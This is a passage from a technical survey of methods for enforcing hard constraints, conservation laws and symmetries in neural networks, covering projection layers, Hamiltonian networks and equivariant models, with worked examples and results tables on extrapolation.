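Losing part of the gradient can be more harmful when the constraints are inequalities. Suppose an output must lie between −1 and 1, the true value is 0.7, and the raw output is 3. The layer returns 1, which is too high. A slightly smaller raw output would also give 1, so the gradient is zero and this example does not help correct the weights. In *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, Schneider and Kuhn (2026) argue that every layer that moves forbidden points onto the boundary has this weakness, because it maps many raw outputs to the same point.

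Their alternative starts from an anchor point u₀ inside the set and returns

p(u) = u₀ + r(‖u − u₀‖²)·(q(u) − u₀)

Here q(u) is u if u is allowed, and otherwise the point where the line from the anchor to u leaves the set. The factor r increases with distance and approaches 1 without reaching it. For example, suppose the allowed set is the interval from −1 to 1. With the anchor at 0 and r(ρ) = (1 + ρ)/(2 + ρ), a raw output of 3 becomes 0.91 and a raw output of 10 becomes 0.99. Schneider and Kuhn prove that, for closed convex sets, no two raw outputs give the same result and that, wherever the gradient exists, it is nonzero in every direction. The gradient can still become very small. In the example above, the slope is 0.05 at a raw output of 3 and 0.002 at 10.

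The soft-radial layer also moves outputs that were already allowed. It turns 0.5 into 0.28, so the proof that projection never increases the error does not apply, and the network has to learn to compensate. The layer also cannot return a point on the boundary, which matters when the best answer lies there, as when a plan should spend its whole budget. Schneider and Kuhn bound the resulting loss by a multiple of 1 − r(M²), where M is the largest distance from the anchor that the raw outputs can reach. In the example, 1 − r(M²) is about 0.01 for M = 10.

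### Linear constraints

Brandon Amos and Zico Kolter introduced OptNet, an early projection layer, in 2017. It solves a quadratic optimisation problem inside the network on every forward pass. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann (2025) point out in *ENFORCE* that solving an optimisation problem for each example severely limits the size of the network and the dataset.

DC3, a method from 2021 by Priya Donti, David Rolnick and Kolter, avoids the full problem. The network predicts some of the outputs, and the equality constraints determine the rest. Gradient steps then reduce any violations of the inequalities. DC3 promises to satisfy the constraints only in the limit of many steps, and only if they are linear. The first stage can also fail. Min and Azizan give the example

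x·y₁ + (x − 1)·y₂ = 1

This equation fixes y₂ at x = 0 and y₁ at x = 1, so neither output is free for the network to choose at both inputs.

HardNet handles linear constraints of the form b_low ≤ Ay ≤ b_high with one formula, where A and both bounds may depend on the input:

y = y_raw + A⁺[ReLU(b_low − A·y_raw) − ReLU(A·y_raw − b_high)]

The first ReLU measures any shortfall below the lower bounds and the second any excess above the upper ones. The matrix A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ converts these amounts into a change in the outputs. Since A·A⁺ is the identity, multiplying the formula by A shows that every constrained quantity that violated a bound moves exactly onto it, and every other constrained quantity keeps its value. The formula requires that some output satisfies all the constraints and that the rows of A are independent, so there can be no more constrained quantities than outputs.

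HardNet's projection returns the nearest allowed point when there is only one constrained quantity or when all the constraints are equalities. In other cases it can return a different point and increase the error. For example, suppose the constraints are y₂ ≤ 0 and y₁ + 5y₂ ≤ 10, and the raw output is (0, 1), which breaks only the first. The nearest allowed point is (0, 0), but HardNet sets y₂ to 0 and keeps y₁ + 5y₂ at 5, so it returns (5, 0). If the true value is (0, 0), the error grows from 1 to 5. Min and Azizan prove that the error grows by a factor of at most 1 + 2‖A‖‖A⁺‖, which is about 55 here.

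In their simplest experiment, they fitted a function of one variable using 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested it between −2 and 2. The constraints, which the true function satisfied, ruled out certain output values in each part of the full interval.

| Method | Mean squared error | Largest violation | Evaluation time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.85 | 3.16 | 0.14 |
| Penalty during training | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.15 |
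| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 6.02 |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0 | 0.88 |

HardNet's large advantage came from the information its constraints provided about the 40% of the test interval that contained no data. The penalty method applied the same constraints only at the training points, and its network performed worse than the plain one.

A second experiment steered a simulated vehicle around two obstacles. HardNet never violated the safety constraints, while a network trained with a penalty did. On the control objective, where lower is better, HardNet scored 519 and the penalty-trained network scored 480. A conventional safe controller, which changes a given controller's actions as little as possible, scored 948. HardNet took 2.7 milliseconds to compute its actions for the test set, compared with 579 milliseconds for the conventional controller. Both safe methods derive their constraints from the vehicle's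 equations of motion, so their safety depends on those equations being right.

### What universal approximation adds

Min and Azizan prove that adding the HardNet layer preserves a network's ability to fit any target that satisfies the constraints. Their universal approximation theorem says that if ordinary networks can approximate every function in some class as closely as desired, then networks with the layer can do the same for every function in that class that satisfies the constraints. The proof uses the bound on error growth. The layer multiplies an ordinary network's error by at most a fixed factor, so if that network is close enough to the target, the final error is as small as desired.

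The theorem assumes a closed, bounded region of inputs, partly because the factor 1 + 2‖A‖‖A⁺‖ depends on the input. If A varies continuously, this factor has a maximum on such a region, but it could grow without limit on an unbounded one. Similarly, no single ordinary ReLU network can stay close to x² for all x, because its output becomes linear when |x| is large enough.

The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, so it does not guarantee accurate extrapolation even when its region includes the test inputs. Between 0 and 5 radians per second, some weights approximate the friction law 0.1v + 0.1v² and others approximate 0.1v. Both laws oppose the motion, so a constraint that friction must oppose motion allows either one. Training on slow swings can produce weights that approximate the wrong law without contradicting the theorem.

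### Convex sets

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) computes the true nearest point for a wide range of convex sets, including balls, cones and sets defined by linear constraints. It uses operator splitting, which replaces one hard projection with two easy ones.

For constraints of the form l ≤ Cy ≤ u, where C is a matrix, the layer introduces extra variables w and looks for a pair (y, w) that lies in two sets. In the first set, w equals Cy, so projecting onto it takes only matrix multiplication. In the second, every entry of w lies between its bounds, so projecting onto it means clipping each entry. The layer alternates between the two projections, with a small adjustment after each round that steers the result towards the pair whose y is nearest to the raw output. Unlike HardNet's formula, this method allows more constraints than outputs.

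The alternation converges if some point satisfies all the equalities and strictly satisfies all the inequalities. In practice the layer stops after a fixed number of rounds. Its output satisfies the equalities exactly and the inequalities approximately, and more rounds can make the error as small as desired.

Differentiating through every round would take a lot of memory. Πnet avoids this by using the fact that, at convergence, another round changes nothing. Suppose a process settles where s = 0.5s + y. A small change in y then gives ds = 0.5ds + dy, so ds/dy = 2, regardless of how many rounds the process took to settle. The same calculation with matrices, which uses the implicit function theorem, gives the gradient of the projection. Grontas and colleagues recommend training with the layer in place, because adding it only after training can give worse results.

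Grontas and colleagues trained networks to solve optimisation problems with 1,000 variables, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities. Πnet solved the vast majority of test problems with violations below 0.001 and objectives within 5% of the optimum. It took about 6 milliseconds per problem, compared with 10 seconds for a conventional solver. DC3 was faster, but it violated the constraints by too much for its solutions to be useful, and its training diverged until they retuned it. In another application, Πnet planned routes for a fleet of vehicles within limits on speed and acceleration. The constraints did not include collision avoidance, because it is not convex.

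### Nonlinear constraints

For a curved constraint, ENFORCE replaces the curve with its tangent at the current output, projects onto the tangent, and repeats. Suppose two outputs represent the cosine and sine of an angle, so they must lie on a circle of radius 1. Each step moves a point at distance r from the centre to distance

(r + 1/r)/2

From r = 2, the distance becomes 1.25, then 1.025, then 1.0003. The direction from the centre never changes, so these steps do not correct an error in the angle.

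The first step can overshoot if the starting point is near the centre of the circle. From r = 0.1, it lands at r = 5.05, far outside the circle, although later steps recover. At the exact centre, the constraint has no slope, so the method cannot take a step. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann therefore prove only local convergence, which means the violation shrinks to any chosen tolerance if the raw output starts close enough to an allowed point where the constraints are smooth and independent. Otherwise, some violation may remain.

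ENFORCE's guarantee is weakest outside the training range, because its theorem requires a fairly good raw output and the network is least likely to produce one there. By contrast, an exact projection onto a convex set works however bad the raw output is.

To encourage good raw outputs, Lastrucci and Schweidtmann penalise the distance the layer has to move them. This penalty also supplies a gradient in the directions that the projection would otherwise cancel. They tested ENFORCE on a pair of oscillating functions linked by a nonlinear equation. Its average error was 0.06%, compared with 0.34% for a plain network and 0.94% for a network trained with a penalty for violating the equation. ENFORCE satisfied the equation to within one millionth, while the penalised network violated it by up to 7.8%. The layer added 6 milliseconds per 1,000 inputs. All the test inputs came from the same interval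 as the training data, so these results provide little evidence about extrapolation.

HardNet++, from Goertzen and colleagues, also works with tangents, but it takes shorter, damped steps:

y_next = y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r(y)

where r(y) lists the current violations, J contains the slopes of the constraints, and ε sets the damping. HardNet's own formula never changes a quantity that already satisfies its bounds, so repeating it on curved constraints can get stuck. Damping relaxes that restriction. Under the theorem's conditions, a measure of the total violation shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step.

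Goertzen and colleagues tested the method on planning a vehicle's path around an elliptical obstacle, with 50 variables and 80 constraints. After 500 steps per plan, the largest violation of the obstacle constraint over 100 starting positions was 0.006, compared with 0.066 for DC3 and 0.045 for a network trained with a penalty. The minimized objective was on average 1.4% higher than a conventional solver's, and 18% higher in the worst case. But the plans violated the equations of motion by up to 0.058, whereas DC3's plans satisfied them exactly.

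The obstacle constraint in this test does not meet the theorem's condition that the violation never flattens out. At the centre of the ellipse, a small move in any direction barely changes the violation, so the constraint does not show which way to move.

### Probabilities that avoid forbidden regions

When a car can pass an obstacle on either side, the allowed set has two separate pieces. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) handles such sets by predicting a probability distribution instead of a single point. Its layer, PAL, sets the probability density to zero wherever the output is forbidden and rescales the rest so that the total probability is 1. The allowed set can be any combination of linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not".

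Calculating the total is the hard part. PAL uses polynomials as densities, and the network supplies their coefficients. Suppose the allowed positions run from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3, and the density is proportional to λ₁ + λ₂y². Its total over the allowed positions is 4λ₁ + 17.3λ₂. The numbers 4 and 17.3 do not depend on the input, so PAL computes them once, before training. With more outputs and more complicated regions, this calculation can take a great deal of computing time.

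The guarantee applies to the distribution and to samples drawn from it, but not to its mean. The density in the example is symmetrical, so its mean is 0, in the middle of the obstacle. A system that used only the mean would drive into the obstacle.

### Constraints on the weights

DeepSaDe enforces a rule without a projection layer. It handles rules of the form "if the input satisfies P, the output must satisfy Q", such as refusing a loan to anyone with a low salary and no credit history. During training, it calculates the range of values that can reach the last layer from any permitted input. A logic solver then searches for last-layer weights that satisfy the rule over that whole range while fitting the data as well as possible. Gradient descent trains the earlier layers.

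The trained network needs no extra computation in use. But the guarantee covers only a bounded box of inputs, which by default spans each input's smallest to largest value in the training data. The rule can therefore fail when even one input is outside its training range. Builders can choose a larger box, but the solver then has to find weights that satisfy the rule throughout it.

Training takes between 10 and 500 times as long as for the alternatives. The household-expense model took about 28 hours to train, compared with 4 minutes for a network trained with a penalty, and had a higher squared error (38 compared with 30). The penalised network obeyed the rules on 93.5% of the households, but when Goyal and colleagues searched among slightly altered inputs, they found a violation near 97% of the households.

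### Penalties far from the training data

A penalty for breaking a physical law takes less computation than any of these methods and works with any constraint. Kotchourko, Totounferoush and colleagues (2025), in *Residuals Are Not Enough*, tested whether such a penalty helps a network extrapolate. They trained networks to solve three equations from physics, using either example solutions alone or example solutions plus a penalty for deviating from the equation. They then tested the networks on equations with different coefficients. In the Poisson equation, for instance, the diffusion coefficient ranged from 1 to 5 in training and from 15 to 20 in the "high OOD" test. The table gives the average relative error without further training. A network that always predicted zero would score 1.

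| Equation | Training | Familiar | Slight OOD | Medium OOD | High OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | Data only | 0.0025 | 0.0102 | 0.1225 | 0.5750 |
| | With penalty | 0.0005 | 0.0067 | 0.1326 | 0.7091 |
| Advection–diffusion | Data only | 0.0068 | 0.0434 | 0.8813 | 1.8948 |
| | With penalty | 0.0025 | 0.0260 | 1.2705 | 4.1350 |
| Helmholtz | Data only | 0.0040 | 0.2448 | 1.2165 | 1.2121 |
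| | With penalty | 0.0007 | 0.2363 | 1.2177 | 1.1825 |

The penalty reduced the error in and near the training range by a factor of up to six. In the medium and high tests, it increased the error in five of six cases, though one of those increases was negligible. Kotchourko and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the penalty tied the network more closely to the spatial frequencies that dominate the training solutions, and different coefficients produce different frequencies. The same tendency made the penalised networks more accurate when the researchers continued training on noisy data.

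The correct law was available throughout, but nothing enforced it at the new coefficients. Kotchourko and colleagues did not test a hard-constrained network, so their study does not measure how much one would have helped. The gain could be very large, because each equation and its boundary conditions leave little or no freedom in the solution. But the allowed set C(x) is then close to a single point, so projecting onto it amounts to solving the equation numerically, which is the computation such networks are meant to avoid.

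### Where the guarantee stops

A projection layer guarantees that its output satisfies the constraint for every input for which C(x) is known, non-empty and computed correctly. The output can still be the wrong point in the allowed set. Suppose the composition of the mixture changes with temperature and is (0.1, 0.9) at some temperature far outside the training range. If the network's outputs have levelled off at (0.5, 0.5), the prediction is badly wrong, but the layer leaves it unchanged because it is a valid composition. Sum-to-one rules and conservation laws can also be built into a network's architecture, but that does not remove such errors either.

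The distance that the layer moves an output can still be used to detect some bad raw outputs. If the true value is in the allowed set, the raw output is at least as far from it as from the nearest allowed point, which is where the layer moves the output. A large move therefore proves that the raw output was far from the truth. The raw output can also be far from the truth when the move is small, as the composition (0.5, 0.5) shows.

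C(x) often depends on measurements. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from an obstacle, has to brake at 5 metres per second squared or more to stop in time. If a sensor reports 60 metres, the calculated minimum is 3.3, and the layer will accept a braking rate that leads to a crash.

The allowed set can also be empty, especially in situations that nobody planned for. At 30 metres per second and 40 metres from the obstacle, the car needs to brake at 11.25 metres per second squared or more. If its brakes can deliver at most 8, no output satisfies both constraints. HardNet's theorem does not cover this case, but its formula still returns a number. For a raw output of 10, the formula adds 1.25 to reach the lower bound, subtracts 2 to reach the upper one, and returns 9.25, which violates both.

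## Symmetries and conservation laws built into the architecture

A projection layer corrects an output after the network has computed it. For some properties, builders can instead choose an architecture that guarantees the property for any weights, as the friction formula −v·N² does. The best-known examples are Hamiltonian networks, which conserve an energy, and equivariant networks, which respect a symmetry.

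### A network that outputs an energy

Hamiltonian mechanics describes a frictionless system by a single function H(q, p), its total energy, where q is position and p is momentum. The motion follows from the slopes of H:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p
dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For a pendulum of unit mass and length, q is the angle, p is the angular velocity, and H = ½p² − ω₀² cos q. Hamilton's equations then give dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −ω₀² sin q, the gravity term.

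Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, replaced H with a network that takes in q and p and outputs one number. Software differentiates the network to obtain the two rates of change, and training adjusts the weights until these match the measured rates. Along any path that the model predicts, the chain rule gives

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt)
= (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

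The two terms cancel for any weights and in any state, so the model conserves H even far from its training data.

However, the conserved quantity is the learned H, which may differ from the true energy. Consider a pendulum with ω₀ = 1 and training data with p up to 1. Suppose the learned H is correct in that range and linear in p above it, equal to p − ½ − cos q. Then dq/dt is 1 for every p above 1. A pendulum that passes its lowest point with p = 5 should turn at 5 radians per second, but in the model it turns at 1. When it reaches the top, p has fallen to 3 in the model, while the correct value is about 4.6. The learned H is 3.5 at both points, as guaranteed, but the true energy has fallen from 11.5 to 5.5.

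A good fit to the data does not rule this out. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, point out that training compares only the slopes of H with the data, so small errors in slope can add up to a large error in H. They also prove that if a model's rates of change are off by at most δ in every state it visits, then after time T the true energy is off by at most T·δ times the steepest slope of the true H. The same bound applies to networks without Hamiltonian structure, and in their tests the energy error grew roughly linearly with time for both kinds of network.

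The solver adds a further error because it moves in discrete steps, while the cancellation holds for continuous motion. For a spring with H = ½(q² + p²), each Euler step of size h multiplies H by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, the energy after 100 steps is 2.7 times its initial value. Greydanus and colleagues used a much more accurate Runge–Kutta solver with an error tolerance of 10⁻⁹, making the drift tiny but not zero.

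Symplectic solvers, designed for Hamiltonian equations, avoid a steady drift in H but do not generally conserve it exactly. The simplest one updates p first, then uses the new p to update q. For the spring, it exactly conserves q² + p² − hqp. With a step size of h = 0.1, the energy of a spring released from rest stays within about 5% of its starting value forever.

### Where the advantage comes from

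In the original tests, Hamiltonian networks forecast much better than ordinary ones. For two bodies orbiting each other, their error in total energy was several orders of magnitude lower. Gruver and colleagues found little evidence that energy conservation explains the better forecasts.

Gruver and colleagues compared Hamiltonian networks with neural ODEs, networks that output the rates of change directly. Both forecast the motion of linked pendulums and springs for 20 times as long as the training trajectories. Among models with the same forecasting error, the Hamiltonian networks conserved the true energy no better than the neural ODEs. Gruver and colleagues also trained neural ODEs with a penalty that pushed them towards Hamiltonian structure, but this did not improve the forecasts.

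Most of the advantage came from *second-order structure*, which means that the model sets the rate of change of position equal to the velocity and its network supplies only the acceleration. A neural ODE with this one change came close to the Hamiltonian network on most systems. The pendulum model θ″ = −ω₀² sin θ + g(θ, v) already has this structure, because it is an equation for the acceleration. A gap remained for pendulum chains described by their angles, because their energy has a much shorter formula than their accelerations and is therefore easier to learn. The gap disappeared for springs in ordinary coordinates, where the two formulas are about equally complicated.

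These forecasts were longer than the training trajectories but were not designed to test higher energies. Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026) tested higher energies in *Improving Hamiltonian Learning Through Local Energy Decomposition*. For example, they trained on pendulums with energies up to 4 and tested at 6 and 8. Their own model writes H as the sum of kinetic and potential energy and builds each from functions of a few neighbouring variables. The table gives squared forecasting errors relative to the variance of the true motion, so an error near 1 means the forecast is useless.

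| System | Hamiltonian network, familiar energies | Hamiltonian network, higher energies | Decomposed model, familiar energies | Decomposed model, higher energies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.000027 | 1.3 | 0.00000004 | 0.00000003 |
| Double pendulum | 0.043 | 1.7 | 0.000003 | 0.000008 |
| Chain of springs | 0.20 | 1.8 | 0.005 | 0.065 |

The ordinary Hamiltonian network conserved its learned H throughout, and its forecasts at higher energies were still useless. For the pendulum, Li and colleagues trace the difference to the kinetic energy, which their model writes as

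½ · m⁻¹(q) · p²

The networks supply only the inverse mass m⁻¹ and the potential energy, both of which depend on the angle alone. A pendulum with more energy spins faster but passes through the same angles, so the networks don't have to extrapolate. Values of the momentum p outside the training range enter only through the fixed p² term. In the chain, higher energies stretch the springs further than in training, so the networks must extrapolate, and the error rises about thirteenfold.

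Under familiar conditions, removing the split between kinetic and potential energy increased the chain's error about eightfold, and removing the restriction to neighbouring variables increased it about elevenfold. Both reduced versions were still Hamiltonian, so these results, like those of Gruver and colleagues, suggest that conservation accounts for little of the accuracy.

### Networks that respect a symmetry

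Let g be a transformation such as a rotation. A function f is *equivariant* if

f(g x) = g f(x)

for every input x. For example, if someone rotates a planet's position around its star by 90 degrees, an equivariant model rotates the predicted force by 90 degrees too. A function is *invariant* if f(g x) = f(x), as an energy should be.

Equivariance transfers accuracy from one place to another. Suppose the true function t has the same symmetry as the model. Rotations do not change lengths, so

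|f(g x) − t(g x)| = |g(f(x) − t(x))| = |f(x) − t(x)|

If the true function has the rotational symmetry built into the model, the model's error at any rotated copy of an input equals its error at the original. A model that is accurate on data from one direction is therefore equally accurate in every direction, including directions with no data. Neither a cap nor a projection guarantees that predictions outside the training range are close to the truth.

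In the simplest two-dimensional example, the model calculates the radius r = √(x² + y²) and passes only r to a network N, so that f(x, y) = N(r). Suppose the training data covers angles from 0 to 90 degrees and radii from 1 to 2. At an angle of 200 degrees and a radius of 1.5, the model returns N(1.5), which it learned from the data. At a radius of 4, it returns N(4), which is an extrapolation at every angle.

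Rocha and colleagues tested networks at unseen angles and unseen radii on the target function 1/r². Networks that received only the radius had an error of 0.049 under conditions like those in training and 0.046 at unseen angles. At unseen radii, their error was 4.88, about twice the 2.42 of ordinary networks.

### Following the inference path

Rocha and colleagues explain this pattern with the general rule that a computed quantity has the limits of every fitted component on its *inference path*, the chain of computations that produces it. Fitted components elsewhere in the model do not affect it. In N(r), the model discards the angle before the network runs, so no fitted component handles it. The radius does pass through the network, so the output has the network's usual limits for radii outside the training data.

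The rule correctly predicts that a Hamiltonian network's trajectory is only as good as its learned H. Hamilton's equations conserve the learned H exactly in continuous motion, but any real solver adds some error. The true energy can also drift a long way, as the pendulum with p = 5 shows, because the conserved quantity is the learned H. Rocha and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that such a network conserves energy exactly. They also credit its symplectic integrator, but Greydanus and colleagues used a Runge–Kutta solver, which is not symplectic.

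The example also shows a problem with the rule. A fitted network outputs the value of the learned H directly, yet H stays constant regardless of the fit. A more reliable test is whether a property can be proved for all possible weights.

A fitted component on the path does not always cause a failure, either. Every forecast from Li and colleagues' pendulum model depends on learned functions, but these receive only angles like those in the training data. A ReLU network that has learned a straight line also extrapolates it correctly. The rule is most useful for finding where a model could fail, which requires only the architecture and can be done before training. Whether the model does fail depends on the inputs the fitted component receives and the function it has to extrapolate.

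### Networks built from known functions

People building a network may not know the formula but may still know what kinds of functions it is likely to contain. *Extrapolation and learning equations* (Martius and Lampert, 2016) introduced the equation learner, a network whose units compute sines, cosines, sigmoids or products of two values, or copy their input. When most of its weights are zero, the network can be written as a short formula.

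Martius and Lampert train the network first without a sparsity penalty and then with one. For the last 5% of the steps, they remove the penalty but hold the near-zero weights at zero, which lets the remaining coefficients recover from the shrinkage the penalty caused. They train many such networks and select one with low error on held-out data and few active units, reasoning that the simplest formula that fits is probably the right one.

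The training data came from a simulated pendulum with angles and speeds between −2 and 2, and the far test extended that range to between −4 and 4. The table compares this pendulum with a four-input formula that contains the terms (1 + x₂) sin(πx₁) and x₂x₃x₄, and with a pendulum on a moving cart. Their far tests also extended to twice the training range.

| Target | Result | Equation learner, familiar | Equation learner, far | Ordinary network, far |
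|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Right formula | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.364 |
| Four-input formula | Wrong formula in 9 of 10 runs | 0.010 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Four-input formula, no cosine units | Right formula | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.40 |
| Cart and pendulum | Formula needs division, which no unit provides | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.195 |

When the equation learner found the right formula, its error hardly grew outside the training range; otherwise it extrapolated about as badly as an ordinary network. Its error within the training range was the same either way, so that error could not be used to predict how well it would extrapolate.

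The failures had different causes. For the four-input formula, the correct answer was available, but training got stuck before finding it. The selection rule would have chosen it because it was simpler than the wrong ones. Removing the cosine units solved the problem, but a user would have to know that the formula contains no cosine. For the cart, no amount of training could have found the correct formula, and just outside the training range the equation learner had a larger error than the ordinary network (0.062 compared with 0.018).

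In another test, preferring simpler networks led to a wrong formula. The true formula contained a product of x₂ and a cosine and needed at least six active units. The selected network had only five and replaced the product with an approximation that works for x₂ between −2 and 2. Its far error was still low, but the test also covered x₂ only up to 2.

Even the right formula can give slightly wrong results, because its constants are fitted to data. For the pendulum, one learned coefficient was 0.103 instead of 0.102, so that output is about 1% off at every speed. If a network extrapolates with the wrong formula, its percentage error does not stay constant in this way.

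### Does extrapolation require the exact mechanism?

Rocha and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it is *structurally equivalent* to the mechanism that generated the data. The model's parts and operations must correspond to those of the mechanism, so that the two agree on every valid input by construction. They acknowledge that the claim is not a theorem, but argue that it predicts the observed successes and failures better than architecture, data or scale does.

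How much the claim predicts depends on what "generalises" means. If it means agreeing exactly with the mechanism on every valid input, the claim is close to a definition, because any such model would compute the same function as the mechanism. One of the paper's conditions for refuting the claim has this problem, because it requires a fitted approximation that agrees exactly with a mechanism, even on inputs that an adversary chooses. Anyone who found one could reasonably call it structurally equivalent to the mechanism.

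If "generalises" means predicting well enough for some purpose, the claim is testable but too strong. Newton's law of gravitation predicts most motion in the solar system very accurately, although its structure differs from that of general relativity. The equation learner's approximate product worked at twice the range of its training data. The pendulum model of Li and colleagues contains fitted functions, and its forecasts were almost perfect at energies absent from its training data. Rocha and colleagues could reply that those functions were never used outside their training range.

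Another of their refutation conditions is a real prediction, that more data or parameters should not keep improving a model's extrapolation if the model cannot represent the mechanism exactly. The theorem by Adcock and colleagues on very smooth functions appears to contradict this over a limited distance outside the training range, where the error shrinks as data accumulates.

Rocha and colleagues distinguish accuracy from exactness, so they can describe all these cases as accurate but inexact. But many users only need the error to stay below some tolerance over a known range. An approximation can meet that need if something besides its fit to the training data justifies the tolerance, such as a known limit on how fast the true value can change.

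### Friction in a model that conserves energy

A built-in structure that is wrong limits the accuracy of the model even on its training data. Hamilton's equations imply

∂(dq/dt)/∂q + ∂(dp/dt)/∂p = ∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q = 0

Friction of the form −cp makes this sum −c instead, so no choice of H can reproduce friction in these coordinates, and more data does not help. When Greydanus and colleagues trained a model on data from a real pendulum that was slowly losing energy, the model roughly conserved energy. They describe this as a fundamental limitation of the design.

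One remedy is to add a separate friction term, such as −p·N², to the equation for dp/dt. If the kinetic energy is ½p², this term can never raise the learned H, for the same reason that −v·N² never adds energy to the pendulum.

Gruver and colleagues compared two designs on pendulums with drag. A neural ODE with second-order structure did nearly as well as an existing Hamiltonian design with an added term, and used far fewer parameters. They also tested simulated walking and hopping robots, which have motors and repeatedly hit the ground. On every robot, the Hamiltonian networks forecast worse than ordinary neural ODEs and struggled to fit even the training data. Neural ODEs with second-order structure, which holds with or without friction, gave the best forecasts.

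### A symmetry that the data lacks

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the minimum error that a wrong symmetry causes. An invariant model has to return the same value for an input and all its transformed copies. If the true values differ, the single value with the smallest mean squared error is their average, and the remaining error is their variance. The model's total error therefore cannot be lower than this variance, averaged over all the groups of copies.

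Suppose a worn bearing produces a friction of 0.2 when a pendulum swings to the right and 0.4 when it swings to the left at the same speed. A model that treats the two directions as mirror images must predict the same friction for both. If both directions are equally common in the data, the best prediction is 0.3, and the mean squared error is at least 0.01 however large the network is.

The equivalent limit for classification depends on how often the copies have different labels. Wang and colleagues trained a network to recognise printed digits while treating rotated and mirrored images as identical, which makes a 6 indistinguishable from a 9. The theory predicted an accuracy of at most 90%. The network reached 92.5%, probably because a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. An unconstrained network reached 96.6%. On the digit 6 alone, the constrained network's accuracy was 63%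 and the unconstrained network's was 95%.

In a simulated robot task, the correct action was sometimes to stack two objects and sometimes to push one to the left and the other to the right. A mirror-symmetric controller cannot distinguish left from right, so it can do no better than chance on the pushing task. Its success rate closely followed the predicted limit, which falls from 100% when every task is stacking to 50% when every task is pushing.

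A symmetry can also map the data to inputs that never occur, which Wang and colleagues call *extrinsic* equivariance. An earlier paper, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), argued that an extrinsic symmetry may help learning, but an incorrect one always harms it. The 2023 paper shows that an extrinsic symmetry can also do harm. When the left and right sides of the robot's workspace had different shades of grey, mirrored scenes never occurred, so the symmetry contradicted none of the data. The symmetric controller succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an unconstrained one. The symmetric controller had to learn the shades to tell the sides apart, while the unconstrained one could use position directly.

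The error bounds of Wang and colleagues assume that test data comes from the same distribution as the training data. For extrapolation, an extrinsic symmetry is the more misleading case, because the training data can't be used to check whether the symmetry holds. If the training film shows the pendulum with the worn bearing only while it swings to the right, a mirror-symmetric model can fit the film perfectly, but it then predicts a friction of 0.2 for swings to the left, half the true value.

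### Built-in symmetry at scale

Even when a symmetry is certain, builders can let the network learn it from rotated copies of the training data, which is called data augmentation. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes a trend toward augmentation in generative models trained on large datasets. The most prominent example is AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, in which the equivariant architecture of AlphaFold 2 was dropped. Augmentation is simpler to implement, needs less computation and gives similar performance in such cases. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) reports that models of atoms and molecules without built-in symmetry can match or beat equivariant ones on benchmarks, though they may need longer training.

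Controlled comparisons are more favourable to built-in symmetry. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared equivariant and ordinary transformers trained to predict how rigid bodies interact. The ordinary transformers needed more examples, but data augmentation made up for this with enough passes through the data. The equivariant transformers still performed better at every compute budget tested.

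In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The error fell as a power of computation, with an exponent that depended on the architecture. Ten times as much computation reduced the error by 28% for a network without built-in symmetry and by 60% for the most elaborate equivariant one, so the gap widened with scale. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry did not change the exponent. The architectures differed in more than symmetry, and the experiments were small by industrial standards. Like most such comparisons, they measured accuracy on held-out data similar to the training data and did not test extrapolation.

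An accurate model can still break the symmetry noticeably. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested 64 pretrained networks of this kind, all with very low reported errors, for properties that the true forces must have. A perfect result scores 1, but a symmetry error of only 0.001 lowers the score to 0.37, and one of 0.01 lowers it almost to zero. Families with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98, and most of their scores were 1.000 to three decimals. Three families that have to learn the symmetry scored close to zero.

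The results for conservation were similar. Some of the networks calculate forces as the slopes of a learned energy, much as a Hamiltonian network does, while others predict the forces directly. Two versions of the ORB-v3 model differ mainly in this respect. On a test of whether the forces match the slopes of the energy, the version that uses slopes scored 0.82 and the direct version scored 0.21. Rounding errors lower some of these scores, because many of the models calculate with fewer digits. Hänseroth and Dreßler still see a use for direct prediction, since it is faster and may be the better choice for screening many materials.

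A model can also have one of these properties without the other. The two models in the PET family predict forces that match their learned energy almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99, but both score zero for rotational symmetry.

For some symmetries, there is a way to make any trained network exactly equivariant. If g is a reflection, the average

½[f(x) + g f(g x)]

is equivariant whatever f is, because reflecting x only swaps the roles of the two terms. This takes twice as much computation. Hänseroth and Dreßler recommend it for models that respect rotations but not reflections.

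Rotational symmetry is unusually easy to learn from data, because every angle lies between 0 and 360 degrees and augmentation can cover that range densely. The network then only has to interpolate between angles. Momentum p is unbounded, so no finite set of examples covers every speed at which a pendulum could spin. Building a fixed p² term for kinetic energy into the network covers every speed, if the pendulum's energy has that form.

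## When a learned network supplies the inputs of an exact component

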